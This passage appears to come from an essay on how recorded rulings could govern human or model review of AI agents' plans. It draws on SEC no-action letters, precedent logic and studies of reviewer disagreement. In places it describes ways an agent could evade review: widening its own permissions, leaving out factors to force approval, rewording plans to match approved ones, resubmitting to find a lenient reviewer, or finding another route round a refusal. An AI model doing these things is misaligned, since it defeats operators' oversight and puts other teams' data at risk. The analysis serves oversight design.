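These designs do not transfer directly to AI agents, because a company can act without a letter and accept the risk, while an agent under review can't act until somebody approves its plan. For an agent, relying on a ruling means skipping some or all of the review its plan would otherwise get. Protection from blame matters to the engineer who gave the agent the task.

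Under the SEC's design, Ruling A would cover the bookings copy, and other agents could use it for plans with substantially similar facts. This would save the most work on plans that nearly repeat an earlier one. But someone would still have to judge whether the facts are similar enough, and an agent that judged this alone could widen its own permissions.

The tax design would keep Ruling A in a log that people could inspect, but a reviewer could not give it as a reason for approving another plan. Reviewers could rule quickly without worrying about how a ruling would affect later cases, but past rulings would not save them any work on those cases. A model reviewer could also follow this restriction more fully than tax lawyers do, since the operators could keep the log out of its input.

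Under the health-care design, the engineer who asked could repeat the approved test every night on the same terms, and the operators could not later blame the engineer for doing so. Another team would need its own ruling for an identical test. Under the OLC design, at the other extreme, every reviewer, human or model, would have to accept that "non-production" includes staging copies of production data until someone senior decided otherwise. That would give the most consistent answers but also spread a mistake the furthest, so rulings of this kind deserve a second reviewer.

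An operator can use different designs for different rulings. The record of Ruling A could have another field stating who may rely on it: this task only, any agent whose copy meets the same conditions, or all reviewers.

In all four designs, officials mostly rule on the facts they are given. People who lie to the IRS risk prosecution, but an agent doesn't face that threat. An agent can also get its facts wrong without lying, as the one at PocketOS did by guessing. Software can check some facts far more easily than a tax auditor can, though. For example, a system could apply Ruling A only after confirming where the snapshot was stored and who had used the copy.

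### The SEC staff stop answering

The SEC adopted the first version of its shareholder-proposal rule in 1942, and its staff answered companies' requests for decades. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop giving views on nearly all such requests for the coming season of annual meetings. Goodwin's *SEC Announces Significant Change in Approach to Shareholder Proposals* (2025) quotes their reasons, which were a long government shutdown, a backlog of other filings and the "extensive body of guidance" already available, in effect enough for people to use without the staff's help.

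The staff made one exception, for the argument that state law doesn't allow shareholders to vote on a proposal. SEC chair Paul Atkins had suggested that nonbinding proposals might be improper under Delaware law. The staff thought this question lacked guidance, but no company asked about it all season.

For everything else, a company could get a different kind of letter if it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff would reply that, solely because of that statement, they would not object. Gerber and Gim found that about 95 percent of exclusion notices included the statement. These replies look like the older letters and sit in the same files, but they contain no judgment by the staff. Anyone who counted them as precedents would be counting companies' opinions of their own arguments. Similarly, if an AI reviewer approved every plan that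 an agent described as authorized, its approvals would contain no judgment of its own.

On August 14, 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* discontinued all remaining staff replies until further notice, again giving the existing guidance as one reason. Companies must still notify the SEC and the shareholder when they intend to exclude a proposal, and explain why.

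### What companies did without the staff

Some investors had feared that companies would exclude most proposals. They did not. Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, gives these counts from the data firm Proxy Analytics:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| No-action requests and notices | 355 | 227 |
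| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22% | 24% |

Diamond, Donahue and Young (2026) report in *SEC Staff Will No Longer Issue No-Action Guidance* that another firm, Alliance Advisors, found a small change in the opposite direction, from 24 percent to 22 percent. The overall rate hardly changed in either set of figures. Morrison's 2026 season began in July 2025, so it includes a few months under the old process.

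The rate stayed steady, but companies reached it differently. They excluded about 54 proposals for every 100 requests in 2025 and about 77 in 2026. Some of the difference must come from requests that companies or shareholders withdrew, but the staff also refused some requests in 2025. In 2026 companies challenged fewer proposals and the staff refused none. The totals can't show whether companies excluded the same proposals that the staff would have let them exclude.

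Companies did become more selective about whose proposals they challenged. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) reports that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who submits many proposals, nearly doubled. Gerber and Gim put Chevedden's share of the excluded proposals at about 45 percent. They suggest that the threat of a lawsuit restrains companies mainly when the shareholder is an institution with money to litigate.

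Early in the season, 75 of 80 exclusion notices still argued the merits much as before, although the SEC staff had said a bare notice was enough, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses the New SEC No-Action Letter Landscape*. Glass Lewis found that notices cited fewer grounds, an average of 1.54, down from 1.95. After the staff withdrew completely, Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues, in *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*, still advised companies to prepare a full analysis in the old style, because investors or a judge might ask for it.

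### Six lawsuits

Shareholders sued six companies over exclusions during the season, which is few compared with the 174 exclusions but many by past standards. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* counts fewer than 30 such suits in the previous 50 years.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Workforce diversity data | Settled; the proposal won 28.7% of the vote |
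| PepsiCo | Treatment of animals by suppliers | Settled; the proposal won 9% |
| Axon | Political contributions | Settled; the company agreed to disclose them |
| BJ's Wholesale Club | Deforestation risk | Court ordered inclusion; the shareholder later withdrew the proposal |
| UnitedHealth | Effects of acquisitions on health care | Court refused to order inclusion |
| Chubb | Recovering climate-related losses | Court refused to order inclusion |

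Five of the six disputes were about the ordinary-business ground, where the rule's wording is least decisive. Courts split on these disputes, and three early-stage decisions are too few to show how often companies were right. The decisions also give later companies little guidance. Gerber and Gim warn that courts may reach different results because of small differences in the facts or wording, much as the staff did with PG&E and General Motors.

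Investor groups also sued the SEC itself in March 2026. In their complaint, published by Democracy Forward (2026), they argue that the SEC abandoned the procedure in its own rule by sending automatic no-objection letters, and that it should have consulted the public first. The case was still pending in August, when SEC staff stopped sending the letters, which made it less clear what the groups would achieve by winning.

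### Whether a library is enough

In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, a July 2026 speech, Atkins argued that the season had shown the staff's work to be costly and unnecessary. He said that companies had not acted recklessly, lawsuits were rare, and some investor groups had reported more direct agreements with companies than before. Companies and their lawyers already make hard legal judgments without asking the SEC, such as whether a fact is important enough to disclose. In his view, people had relied on the letters because they were available, and he compared taking them away to removing the training wheels from a bicycle.

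The saving in staff time is real and is probably the best part of this argument. The evidence from companies' behavior is weaker. The season came straight after decades of letters that the lawyers knew well, and nobody yet knows how useful those letters will be when the newest substantive answers are ten years old. Even the old answers were not entirely settled, since *Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reports that the staff had reversed part of their guidance that February. Atkins gave an example that also weakens the argument. A company, he said, can conclude without a letter that an issue that was once extraordinary has become ordinary business. Perhaps it can, but another company may conclude the opposite, and without a new letter the rest won't know which of them was right.

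Many investors wanted the SEC staff to return to the no-action process. Zinner, Smith and Roth (2026), in *Statement Commenting on the SEC's Withdrawal from the No Action Process*, wrote that companies and investors had both lost an orderly process and faced uncertainty. In *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Council of Institutional Investors called the staff a fair arbiter whose review also helped companies. Grannis and colleagues note that the staff sometimes suggested narrowing a vague proposal instead of excluding it, which old letters cannot do. A judge in 2026 similarly said that the two sides might have fixed the wording themselves.

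The SEC's experience gives only modest support for letting agents read a large library of past rulings and decide for themselves whether a plan is authorized. Companies were cautious about excluding shareholder proposals partly because they could end up in court or annoy their investors. Including a proposal also did them little harm in many cases, because it was likely to lose the vote. An agent that approves its own plan has no opponent who can sue, and if it deletes another team's data, that team may not hear about the plan until afterwards.

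On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) gives lack of legal authority as the main reason. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, wants states and their courts to settle these questions instead. If the proposal is adopted, the letters will interpret a rule that no longer exists. In December, McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urged Congress to oppose the change.

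*Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, posted on the Harvard forum, asked the SEC to consider the less drastic step of answering only when a shareholder contests an exclusion or the case raises a significant policy question. A reviewer of AI plans could likewise use the library of past rulings for close repeats and rule only on plans that someone disputes or that raise a new question. This would work only if the people a plan could harm heard about it in time to object.

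## How a past ruling constrains the next one

The SEC staff's phrase "substantially similar" leaves much room for argument. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to state more exactly when an old decision settles a new case. The best-known accounts come from John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), he remarks that law students learn to argue from precedent fairly easily, but that the logic behind those arguments has been much harder to state. His result model and reason model are both exact enough for software to apply.

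### Rulings as sets of factors

Both models describe a case by its factors, as the record of Ruling A does. The method comes from older programs that generated arguments about legal cases. One of these, CATO, covered American trade-secret disputes and had 13 factors for each side, as Bench-Capon explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). For example, it counts for the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee to get the secret, and for the defendant if anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart.

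Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, write a decided case as three items: the set of factors present, the reason and the outcome. The reason consists of some or all of the factors that favor the outcome. In this notation Ruling A is

({p1, p2, c1}, {p1, p2}, approve)

because the reviewer wrote that the agent had made the copy for the task (p2) and that the snapshot could restore it (p1). Some researchers leave the reason out. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), an evaluation of language models on legal reasoning, represents a case by its factors and outcome alone, which is enough for the result model but not for the reason model. Neither version has a place for the conditions or tool versions in Ruling A's record, so a reviewer has to check those separately.

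### The result model

Under the result model, a past ruling settles a new plan only if the new plan is at least as strong for the same outcome. Let *F*⁺ be the factors for approval in the old case and *F*⁻ the factors against, and let *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ be the same for the new plan. A past approval then forces a new approval if

*F*⁺ ⊆ *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ ⊆ *F*⁻.

This means the new plan has everything that favored approval last time, and nothing against it that was absent last time. For a past refusal, the plus and minus signs are swapped, so the new plan has everything that counted against approval last time, and nothing in its favor that was absent last time.

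Suppose the engineer tells the agent by name to delete the bookings copy once the test is over. The plan then has factors p1, p2, p3 and c1. These include both factors that supported Ruling A and a third supporting factor, with no new factor against, so the reviewer must approve the plan.

If another team has started to use the copy, the plan has p1, p2, c1 and c2. Ruling A doesn't settle this plan, because c2 is new and the reviewer may distinguish the plan from the one in Ruling A. Ruling A also doesn't settle a plan with only p1 and c1. In that plan, a snapshot can restore the copy, but this agent didn't make it; an earlier task may have left it behind. In both cases the reviewer may approve or refuse on the merits, and either decision can become a precedent.

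### The reason model

The result model makes no use of what the reviewer wrote. In the reason model, a reviewer who approves a plan has ranked the stated reason above all the factors against the plan. Ruling A therefore gives the ranking {p1, p2} > {c1}. Adding factors to the stronger side, or taking some from the weaker side, should not reverse that. So if *R* is the reason for an approval, *W* is any set of factors for approval and *L* is any set of factors against,

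*W* > *L* whenever *R* ⊆ *W* and *L* ⊆ *F*⁻.

Refusals produce rankings in the same way, with the sides exchanged.

A precedent library, called a case base in the legal literature, is consistent if its rulings never rank two sets *Y* and *Z* as both *Y* > *Z* and *Z* > *Y*. A later reviewer may decide a plan in any way that keeps the library consistent after the new ruling is added.

The reviewer can refuse to let the AI delete the copy that another team now uses because of c2. This refusal, which we will call Ruling B, ranks {c2} above {p1, p2}, which is compatible with Ruling A. But the reviewer can't refuse the same plan because of c1, since that would rank {c1} above {p1, p2}, the reverse of Ruling A. Lawyers follow much the same principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a court cannot distinguish a precedent by pointing to something that was already present in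 it, because that would imply the earlier court had weighed the reasons wrongly.

For Ruling A as recorded, the two models agree on every plan, since the reason includes every factor in favor. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as the special case of the reason model in which this is true of every ruling. The models can give different results when the reason leaves out some of those factors. Suppose the reviewer had written only "a snapshot can restore the data". The reason would then be p1 alone, and the ranking would be {p1} > {c1}. Under the reason model, a later reviewer who gets the plan with only p1 and c1 must approve it, because c1 is the only possible ground for refusal, and refusing would rank c1 above p1.

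The shorter reason authorizes more because it leaves out who made the copy. It would have committed later reviewers to approving the deletion of customer records that another task or person had put on the server. The reviewer may not have meant to decide that.

Bench-Capon discusses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 Alabama case over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had taken steps to keep the recipe secret and the product was unique, but competitors could easily copy it. Mason won. On the result model, the security measures and uniqueness together outweighed ease of copying, so a later plaintiff with an ordinary product could not rely on the case. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed copying. Bench-Capon therefore reads the decision as ranking the security measures alone above ease of copying, which lets many more plaintiffs rely on it.

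That reading rests on the court's silence, which is a rather weak basis for a ranking. A reviewer of AI plans can do better by listing the factors in the stated reason for an approval and asking whether the plan would have deserved approval without each one. A reviewer who isn't sure about a factor should keep it in. The next reviewer can still approve a plan that lacks that factor, but if the reason omits a factor that mattered, the next reviewer may have to approve a plan they would otherwise reject.

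### Precedents as rules

Some legal theorists hold that a court deciding a hard case lays down a rule, which later courts apply to any facts that fit it. On this view, Ruling A might become "approve the deletion if a snapshot can restore the data and the same task created it". Software could easily apply this rule. But if the rule has no exceptions, it also covers data that another team uses and deletions across several systems, neither of which the reviewer considered.

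With six factors there are 64 possible combinations. The number in which Ruling A would force an approval depends on the model and on the stated reason:

| Reason given for Ruling A | Result model | Reason model | Rule without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| p1 alone | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Some combinations will be far more common than others, so the counts are only a rough guide to how many real plans each version would let through.

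People who favor the rule view can answer that later courts can narrow a rule when they distinguish a case. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lower courts can do this too, even to rulings they have no power to overrule. It is odd to say that a rule binds a court that can keep adding exceptions to it. Lawyers also don't usually think that distinguishing a case changes the law. They tend to think the law already contained distinctions that the earlier court had no need to mention.

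The practical difference is smaller than it looks, as long as there are limits on how courts narrow rules. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves two models of precedent equivalent. In one, courts may narrow an earlier rule only if it still supports the earlier results. In the other, they must respect the ranking of reasons. An operator could therefore store Ruling A as a rule with exceptions, provided that whoever adds an exception checks the narrower rule against every ruling that relied on the old one. The paper favors the view that many courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, each responding to the case in front of it. That suits plan review fairly well, because nobody has to decide in advance how c2 compares with everything else.

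Unlike judge-made law, an authorization class starts with a written text. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) studies how courts use earlier decisions about the words of a statute. Some decisions give criteria for applying a phrase, and others establish only that a particular thing falls under it. In 2011, for instance, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that documenting a cost and recording it in the company's books was enough to count as "incurring the cost" under a regional tax exemption. Araszkiewicz classes this as the second kind of decision, which usually leaves the criteria open to debate.

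Ruling A is also of that kind, because it holds that the class covers one plan. The reviewer could instead have defined "non-production" as "not needed by any service that customers use". Later reviewers could apply this definition to many more plans, including deleting a copy that another team needs. A reviewer who writes a definition is close to rewriting the class, and should probably have the authority to do that.

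### Arguments from overall similarity

Exact models leave many plans undecided, and a reviewer may still want help from the library of past rulings. That help is usually an analogy, an appeal to a past case that is similar but not similar enough to bind. In law, analogies are only persuasive. One objection to the view that a precedent's force comes from its underlying justification, rather than from the ruling, is that every good analogy would then bind too.

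Consider a plan with p1, p3 and c1. A user names an old copy of customer data and asks the agent to delete it, and a snapshot exists, but the agent did not make the copy. Ruling A, with p1 and p2 as its reason, doesn't settle the matter. CATO would construct an argument in three steps:

1. One side cites the past case with the most factors in common. Here that is Ruling A, which shares p1 and c1.
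2. The other side points out a difference, such as the absence of p2, or cites a case that overlaps at least as much and went the other way.
3. The first side answers that something else makes up for the difference. The user's request (p3) might stand in for p2, since both suggest that the agent has some business deleting this data.

The third step is only as good as the match between the factors. Bribery can plausibly replace deception in a trade-secret case, because both are improper ways of getting the secret. Bench-Capon complains that some programs also generate replies in which the factors are unrelated, and leave users to work out which replies are good.

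Bench-Capon's remedy is to divide a case into issues and compare factors only within each issue. This also addresses a weakness in Horty's models, where a difference on one point can let a court escape a precedent about another. Mason's opponent had breached a confidence, so a later defendant who had instead bribed an employee could use that difference to avoid the precedent, even though it has no bearing on whether an easily copied recipe can be a secret.

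An operator might divide the decision about a deletion into two issues, both of which must favor the plan. The first is whether the agent has authority to delete the data, which depends on p2, p3 and c2. The second is how bad a mistake would be, which depends on p1, c1 and c3. In the new plan, p3 supports the agent's authority and nothing counts against it. Ruling A ranks p1 above c1, so the second issue also favors the plan, and the reviewer should approve it. Without the division into issues, the reviewer could have decided the same plan either way.

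But this result depends on which issue the operator assigns p2 to. A copy that the agent made an hour ago duplicates data that still exists elsewhere, so p2 also affects how much harm a mistake could do. If p2 belongs under both issues, as Bench-Capon allows for some factors, the past rulings no longer settle whether the plan is authorized. Dividing cases into issues makes past rulings more useful, but it also gives whoever chooses the divisions some control over what those rulings authorize.

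Araszkiewicz accepts a much looser argument, in which one shared feature can be enough to carry over a conclusion from an old case. Critics can test the argument by asking whether the shared feature is relevant, whether another case shares more features and supports the opposite conclusion, and whether the old decision is out of date or too recent to be well established. These are sensible questions for a reviewer, but they don't produce a definite answer that would justify skipping the review.

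### Who chooses the factors

Horty's models start from a list of factors, and whoever writes the list has considerable influence over the results. If the list omitted use by another team, a reviewer could not refuse the shared copy without contradicting Ruling A. Deciding which factors are present in a real case also takes judgment. Bench-Capon warns readers not to rely in court on the paper's analysis of past cases.

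CATO's factors come largely from a published summary of trade-secret law, and each has written conditions for when it applies. An operator could draw up a similar list from the purpose of the authorization class and from past incidents. The agent that proposes a plan should not mark the plan's factors, because it could turn an open question into a forced approval by leaving out c2.

A fixed list of factors also makes a past ruling harder to evade. A reviewer who dislikes Ruling A might try to avoid following it by pointing out that the new copy contains invoices instead of bookings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a difference should count only if it makes a better case against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. With a fixed list, the reviewer would have to argue openly for adding a new factor.

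In CATO, the absence of a factor for one side is not in general a reason for the other side. The one exception is security measures, where taking them favors the plaintiff and taking none is a separate factor for the defendant. The list of factors for deletions has no such pair for snapshots. If the reason for Ruling A had been only that the agent made the copy (p2), the reviewer would have to approve a plan with p2 and c1 but no snapshot, even though nobody could undo the deletion. Adding a factor against approval, c4, for data that nobody can restore would let the reviewer distinguish Ruling A.

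Many facts also come in degrees. A snapshot may be an hour old or a month old, and a copy may hold ten customer records or ten million. The result model extends to such facts, just as ConLeash compares the scope of a new call with the scope of an approved one. Say the snapshot in Ruling A was three hours old and the copy held 2,000 customer records. A plan with a one-hour-old snapshot and 500 records is at least as strong, so the reviewer must approve it if nothing else counts against it. Ruling A does not settle whether to approve a plan with the same snapshot and 50,000 records.

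It is less clear what a reviewer should do under the reason model. If the stated reason is "a recent snapshot", later reviewers can't tell whether a snapshot from the day before would be recent enough. The reviewer could add a threshold, such as 24 hours, but would then be deciding about snapshots nobody has looked at, which was Hart's worry about rules. Recording the snapshot's actual age is safer, though it makes the ruling narrower.

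Eventually a plan will have a factor that no earlier ruling recorded, such as a legal duty to keep the data because the company is in a lawsuit. Under the models, a new factor against a plan leaves the reviewer free to refuse it. But the models treat the factor as absent from the earlier case, when perhaps nobody checked. If the bookings copy was under the same legal duty, the new plan isn't really different, and one of the two decisions is probably wrong. The reviewer can check the recorded facts of Ruling A. If they don't settle the question, the entry for the new factor should be "unknown", and a person should decide whether Ruling A still deserves any weight.

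### When past rulings contradict each other

Suppose another reviewer, who has not seen Ruling A, refuses the plan with p1, p2, p3 and c1 because of the customer records. Call this Ruling C. It ranks {c1} above {p1, p2, p3}, and so also above {p1, p2}, but Ruling A ranks {p1, p2} above {c1}, so the library is now inconsistent. If the same plan comes up again, Ruling A requires approval and Ruling C requires refusal. No further ruling can make the library consistent again, so a reviewer who strictly followed the basic definition of constraint could not decide anything.

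One way to avoid conflicting precedents is to check each ruling against the earlier ones before filing it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo prove in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) that, under the result model, two opposite precedents can govern the same new case only if they already conflict with each other. A consistent library therefore never requires a reviewer to reach opposite decisions on the same plan. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for the reason model, in which they reduce each ruling to its reason and the factors that favored the opposite outcome. The library is consistent exactly when there is a way to assign an outcome to every combination of factors that fits all the reduced rulings and never changes a plan from authorized to unauthorized because it gains a favorable factor or loses an unfavorable one. Software could run either check in the background.

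Checks before filing won't catch every contradiction if reviewers work at the same time, and several copies of a model could file contradictory rulings within a minute. Di Florio and colleagues suggest treating two court decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, so that neither binds the other, because the judges may not have been able to read each other's reasons.

When rulings in the library contradict each other, their rank and date can often resolve the conflict. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, formalize the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In their main example, a court finds six relevant precedents that conflict. It can drop two because they come from county courts, whose decisions don't bind it, and another because the Supreme Court later overruled it.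 Their 2024 paper also covers decisions that lose their force because the court was unaware of a binding precedent.

Under that last principle, Ruling C would not count as precedent if a model made it and the operator treats engineers' rulings as binding on models. The model should have followed Ruling A but did not know about it, perhaps because its search failed. If engineers of equal rank had made both rulings, only the dates would be left to decide between them. Following the later ruling is simple, but the later reviewer may have been the careless one. For a deletion, it would be safer to ask a third person and retire whichever ruling turns out to be wrong.

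Reviewers also need a way to keep working while rulings conflict. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalizes the reason model to drop the assumption of consistency, and shows that inconsistent case bases can still constrain later decisions sensibly. A workable rule for a plan library would forbid new contradictions and tolerate old ones until someone resolves them. The conflict over c1 would then not affect Ruling B's ranking of c2.

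### Unequal force for approvals and refusals

Horty's models treat the two outcomes symmetrically. This makes sense for a civil court, where a wrong decision for the plaintiff is roughly as bad as a wrong decision for the defendant. With an AI agent, the harms can be very different, because a wrong refusal usually causes delay while a wrong approval can cause data loss.

Suppose a full review costs $20 and always finds the right answer, a wrong refusal costs $100 in delay, and a wrong approval costs $20,000 in repairs. Following a past approval without a review is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong for the new plan is below 0.1 percent ($20 / $20,000). For a past refusal, the limit is 20 percent ($20 / $100). A new plan might therefore resemble an old one closely enough to justify following a refusal but not an approval.

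Codex and Claude Code already tend to give refusals more force than approvals. A precedent library could do something similar by reading approvals under the result model and refusals under the reason model. For an approval, reviewers would treat every favorable factor in the old case as part of the reason, regardless of the recorded reason. The plan with only p1 and c1 would then go to a full review even if the reason given for Ruling A was p1 alone. Refusals would keep their stated reasons, so Ruling B, which refused a deletion because another team was using the copy, would also rule out deleting a shared copy with no customer records in it, unless the plan had a new factor in its favor. The definition of consistency needs no change, because the result model is a special case of the reason model.

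Operators could go further and make refusals by senior people bind more tightly. Di Florio and colleagues mention a proposal under which higher courts' precedents bind more tightly than those of equals. It uses the strict model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, whatever else is true of the new case. The proposal concerns the rank of the court, so applying it to refusals is an extension. Ruling B would cover 8 of the 64 combinations under the result model, 16 under the reason model and 32 under the strict model. Under the strict model, it would amount to a ban on deleting anything that another team uses.

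Broad refusals do less harm if a past refusal sends a plan to a person instead of ending the matter. Otherwise, they could pile up until the agent could do very little, and someone who refuses a plan in a hurry, with a vague reason, could block a great deal of useful work. An agent might also look for another route to the same result, as one did to a practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. With a person reviewing the plan, a mistaken refusal leads to one extra review, and the engineer who wanted the deletion will probably complain the same day. If a deletion is approved by mistake, the team that was using the deleted copy may not find out until it next needs the data.

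## Whether recorded rulings make decisions more consistent

Horty's models define when a new ruling is consistent with older ones. They don't cover why an operator should want that consistency, or whether real reviewers become more consistent when they have past rulings to consult. The usual arguments for precedent are that like cases deserve like treatment, that people need to predict decisions, and that the answer shouldn't depend on who gives it. These arguments developed in courts, where both sides are people and can speak for themselves. In plan review, a machine makes the request, and the people with the most to lose often don't know about it.

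### Like treatment for whom

Suppose one reviewer approves the deletion in Ruling A and another refuses an identical deletion the next day. The losing party in a court case could complain that this was unfair, but here the agent has lost nothing of its own, and the engineer who assigned the task has lost perhaps an hour.

The customers whose records are in the copies have more at stake, but they need a correct ruling more than equal treatment. If Ruling A was wrong, repeating it exposes a second group of customers to the same risk and does nothing for the first. Peters argues more generally in *Foolish Consistency* that consistency has no value in itself, and that a court should pursue it only when doing so serves justice. On this view, if two similar people get different results, the problem is that one of them got the wrong result.

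A defender of precedent can answer that the later reviewer may be the one who is mistaken. If two equally good reviewers have the same facts and disagree, each is as likely as the other to be right, so following the earlier ruling is no less accurate on average and treats everyone alike. That is a decent argument for a court following its own past decisions, but it is weaker for AI plans, because the later reviewer often knows something new, such as an accident since the first ruling. A 50% chance of being right is also far too low for an approval if a wrong one can destroy data.

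*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* raises a different objection. It argues that courts rarely face the same question twice, so the maxim "treat like cases alike" is a poor basis for precedent, and that stability, predictability and constraint on decision-makers are better ones. The objection is weaker for AI agents, which may propose the same deletion every night.

### Predicting the answer

An agent that can read Ruling A can put a snapshot on separate storage before it proposes a deletion, which avoids a refusal and makes the plan safer. The engineer can find out in advance whether the cleanup is likely to go through. But neither the agent nor the engineer relies on the answer as heavily as a company that has arranged a merger around a tax ruling. An agent can usually draft another plan in seconds, so a surprise refusal delays it very little.

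Other teams may gain more, but only if they can read the rulings. A team that knows reviewers approve the deletion of unshared staging copies can register its use of a copy or keep its data somewhere else. If only agents and reviewers can see the rulings, agents learn how to get approvals without other teams learning how to protect their data. An agent could also learn to describe its plan in the words of an approved one, which is another reason to take the facts from system records where possible.

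### The same answer from every reviewer

The case for agreement between reviewers is stronger when the requester is a machine, because a machine can keep resubmitting a refused plan. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a certain bad plan, an agent that submits it to five reviewers in turn has about a 41 percent chance of getting at least one approval. A binding refusal would keep the chance at 10 percent, provided that later reviewers recognize the plan when the agent rewords it. Software that retries after a failure would have the same effect as an agent deliberately looking for a lenient reviewer.

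Disagreement is also useful because it shows operators where an authorization class is unclear. If every reviewer follows Ruling A, nobody finds out that half of them would have refused the plan without it. To find these disagreements, an operator could have a second reviewer decide a sample of plans without seeing the past rulings, then compare the answers.

### Repeating a mistake faithfully

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose an agent proposes the same plan 100 times, and a reviewer who considers it from scratch each time has a 90 percent chance of deciding correctly.

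| | A fresh, independent decision each time | Everyone follows the first ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two reviewers agree | 82% | 100% |
| Average number of wrong decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong decisions | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 10% |

Precedent makes the reviewers agree without making them more accurate. Reviewers who follow a wrong ruling repeat the same mistake, and as Peters points out, one wrong decision becomes two and eventually a whole line of them. One advantage is that a single correction can end the whole line, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and each repetition may make the ruling look better established.

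Operators can reduce the risk of making a mistaken ruling binding by waiting for other decisions to agree with it. Caputo mentions the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions. An operator might require three reviewers to reach the same answer without seeing one another's reasons. If each has a 10 percent chance of error and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 times. Three copies of one model would not provide that protection because they tend to make the same mistakes.

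### How far written rules leave reviewers divided

All this would matter less if clear rules were enough to make reviewers agree. He and colleagues measured how often they do. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. Their measure of disagreement was entropy:

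*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who gave answer *y*. For a yes-or-no question, with logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models split on two rules more than 85 percent of the time. One of these rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a request for help with an essay. The figures probably overstate how much reviewers would disagree about "non-production systems", because that phrase refers to something definite. But even a definite phrase doesn't help with borderline plans.

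All five models also tended to interpret rules broadly, but to different degrees, and for some rules most of them chose narrow interpretations. Replacing the reviewing model could therefore change what a class covers even if its wording stays the same. Giving the new model the recorded rulings could preserve some of the old model's interpretations.

To test whether instructions on interpretation would reduce disagreement, He and colleagues based 12 on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and tried them on the five most divisive rules. For each rule, disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when no instruction was given. For some rules, many of the instructions reduced disagreement, but only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit.

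In the test of rewritten rules, a single model played 12 interpreters, each following one of the instructions. Another model revised five rules on which the interpreters disagreed. For a rule about minimizing threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. For the other four rules, it also ended below 0.1.

But a rewrite can make a rule easier to agree on by changing what it requires. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and its replacement required the model not to "promote or condone" them. A pasta recipe plainly satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader might say it fails the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning.

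### Deciding from past cases

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested past decisions directly against written rules. Their method, which they first described in 2023, has three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common outcome among the chosen precedents becomes the decision. If there is a tie, the closest case settles it.

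Chen and Zhang tested two kinds of decision. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, participants rated how toxic social media posts were from 1 to 5, and Chen and Zhang compared their ratings with those of earlier raters who had similar experience of online abuse. The comparison groups worked from the communities' published guidelines or from the rating instructions. The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers. Chen and Zhang also ran the same comparisons with a version of GPT-4.

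| Group whose decisions were the target | Gain over written rules, people deciding | Gain over written rules, model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

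The gains, measured in percentage points of accuracy, are large, but the samples are small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The model judged up to 15 past cases for each decision but answered only once when it used the written rules, so some of its gain may come from pooling judgments.

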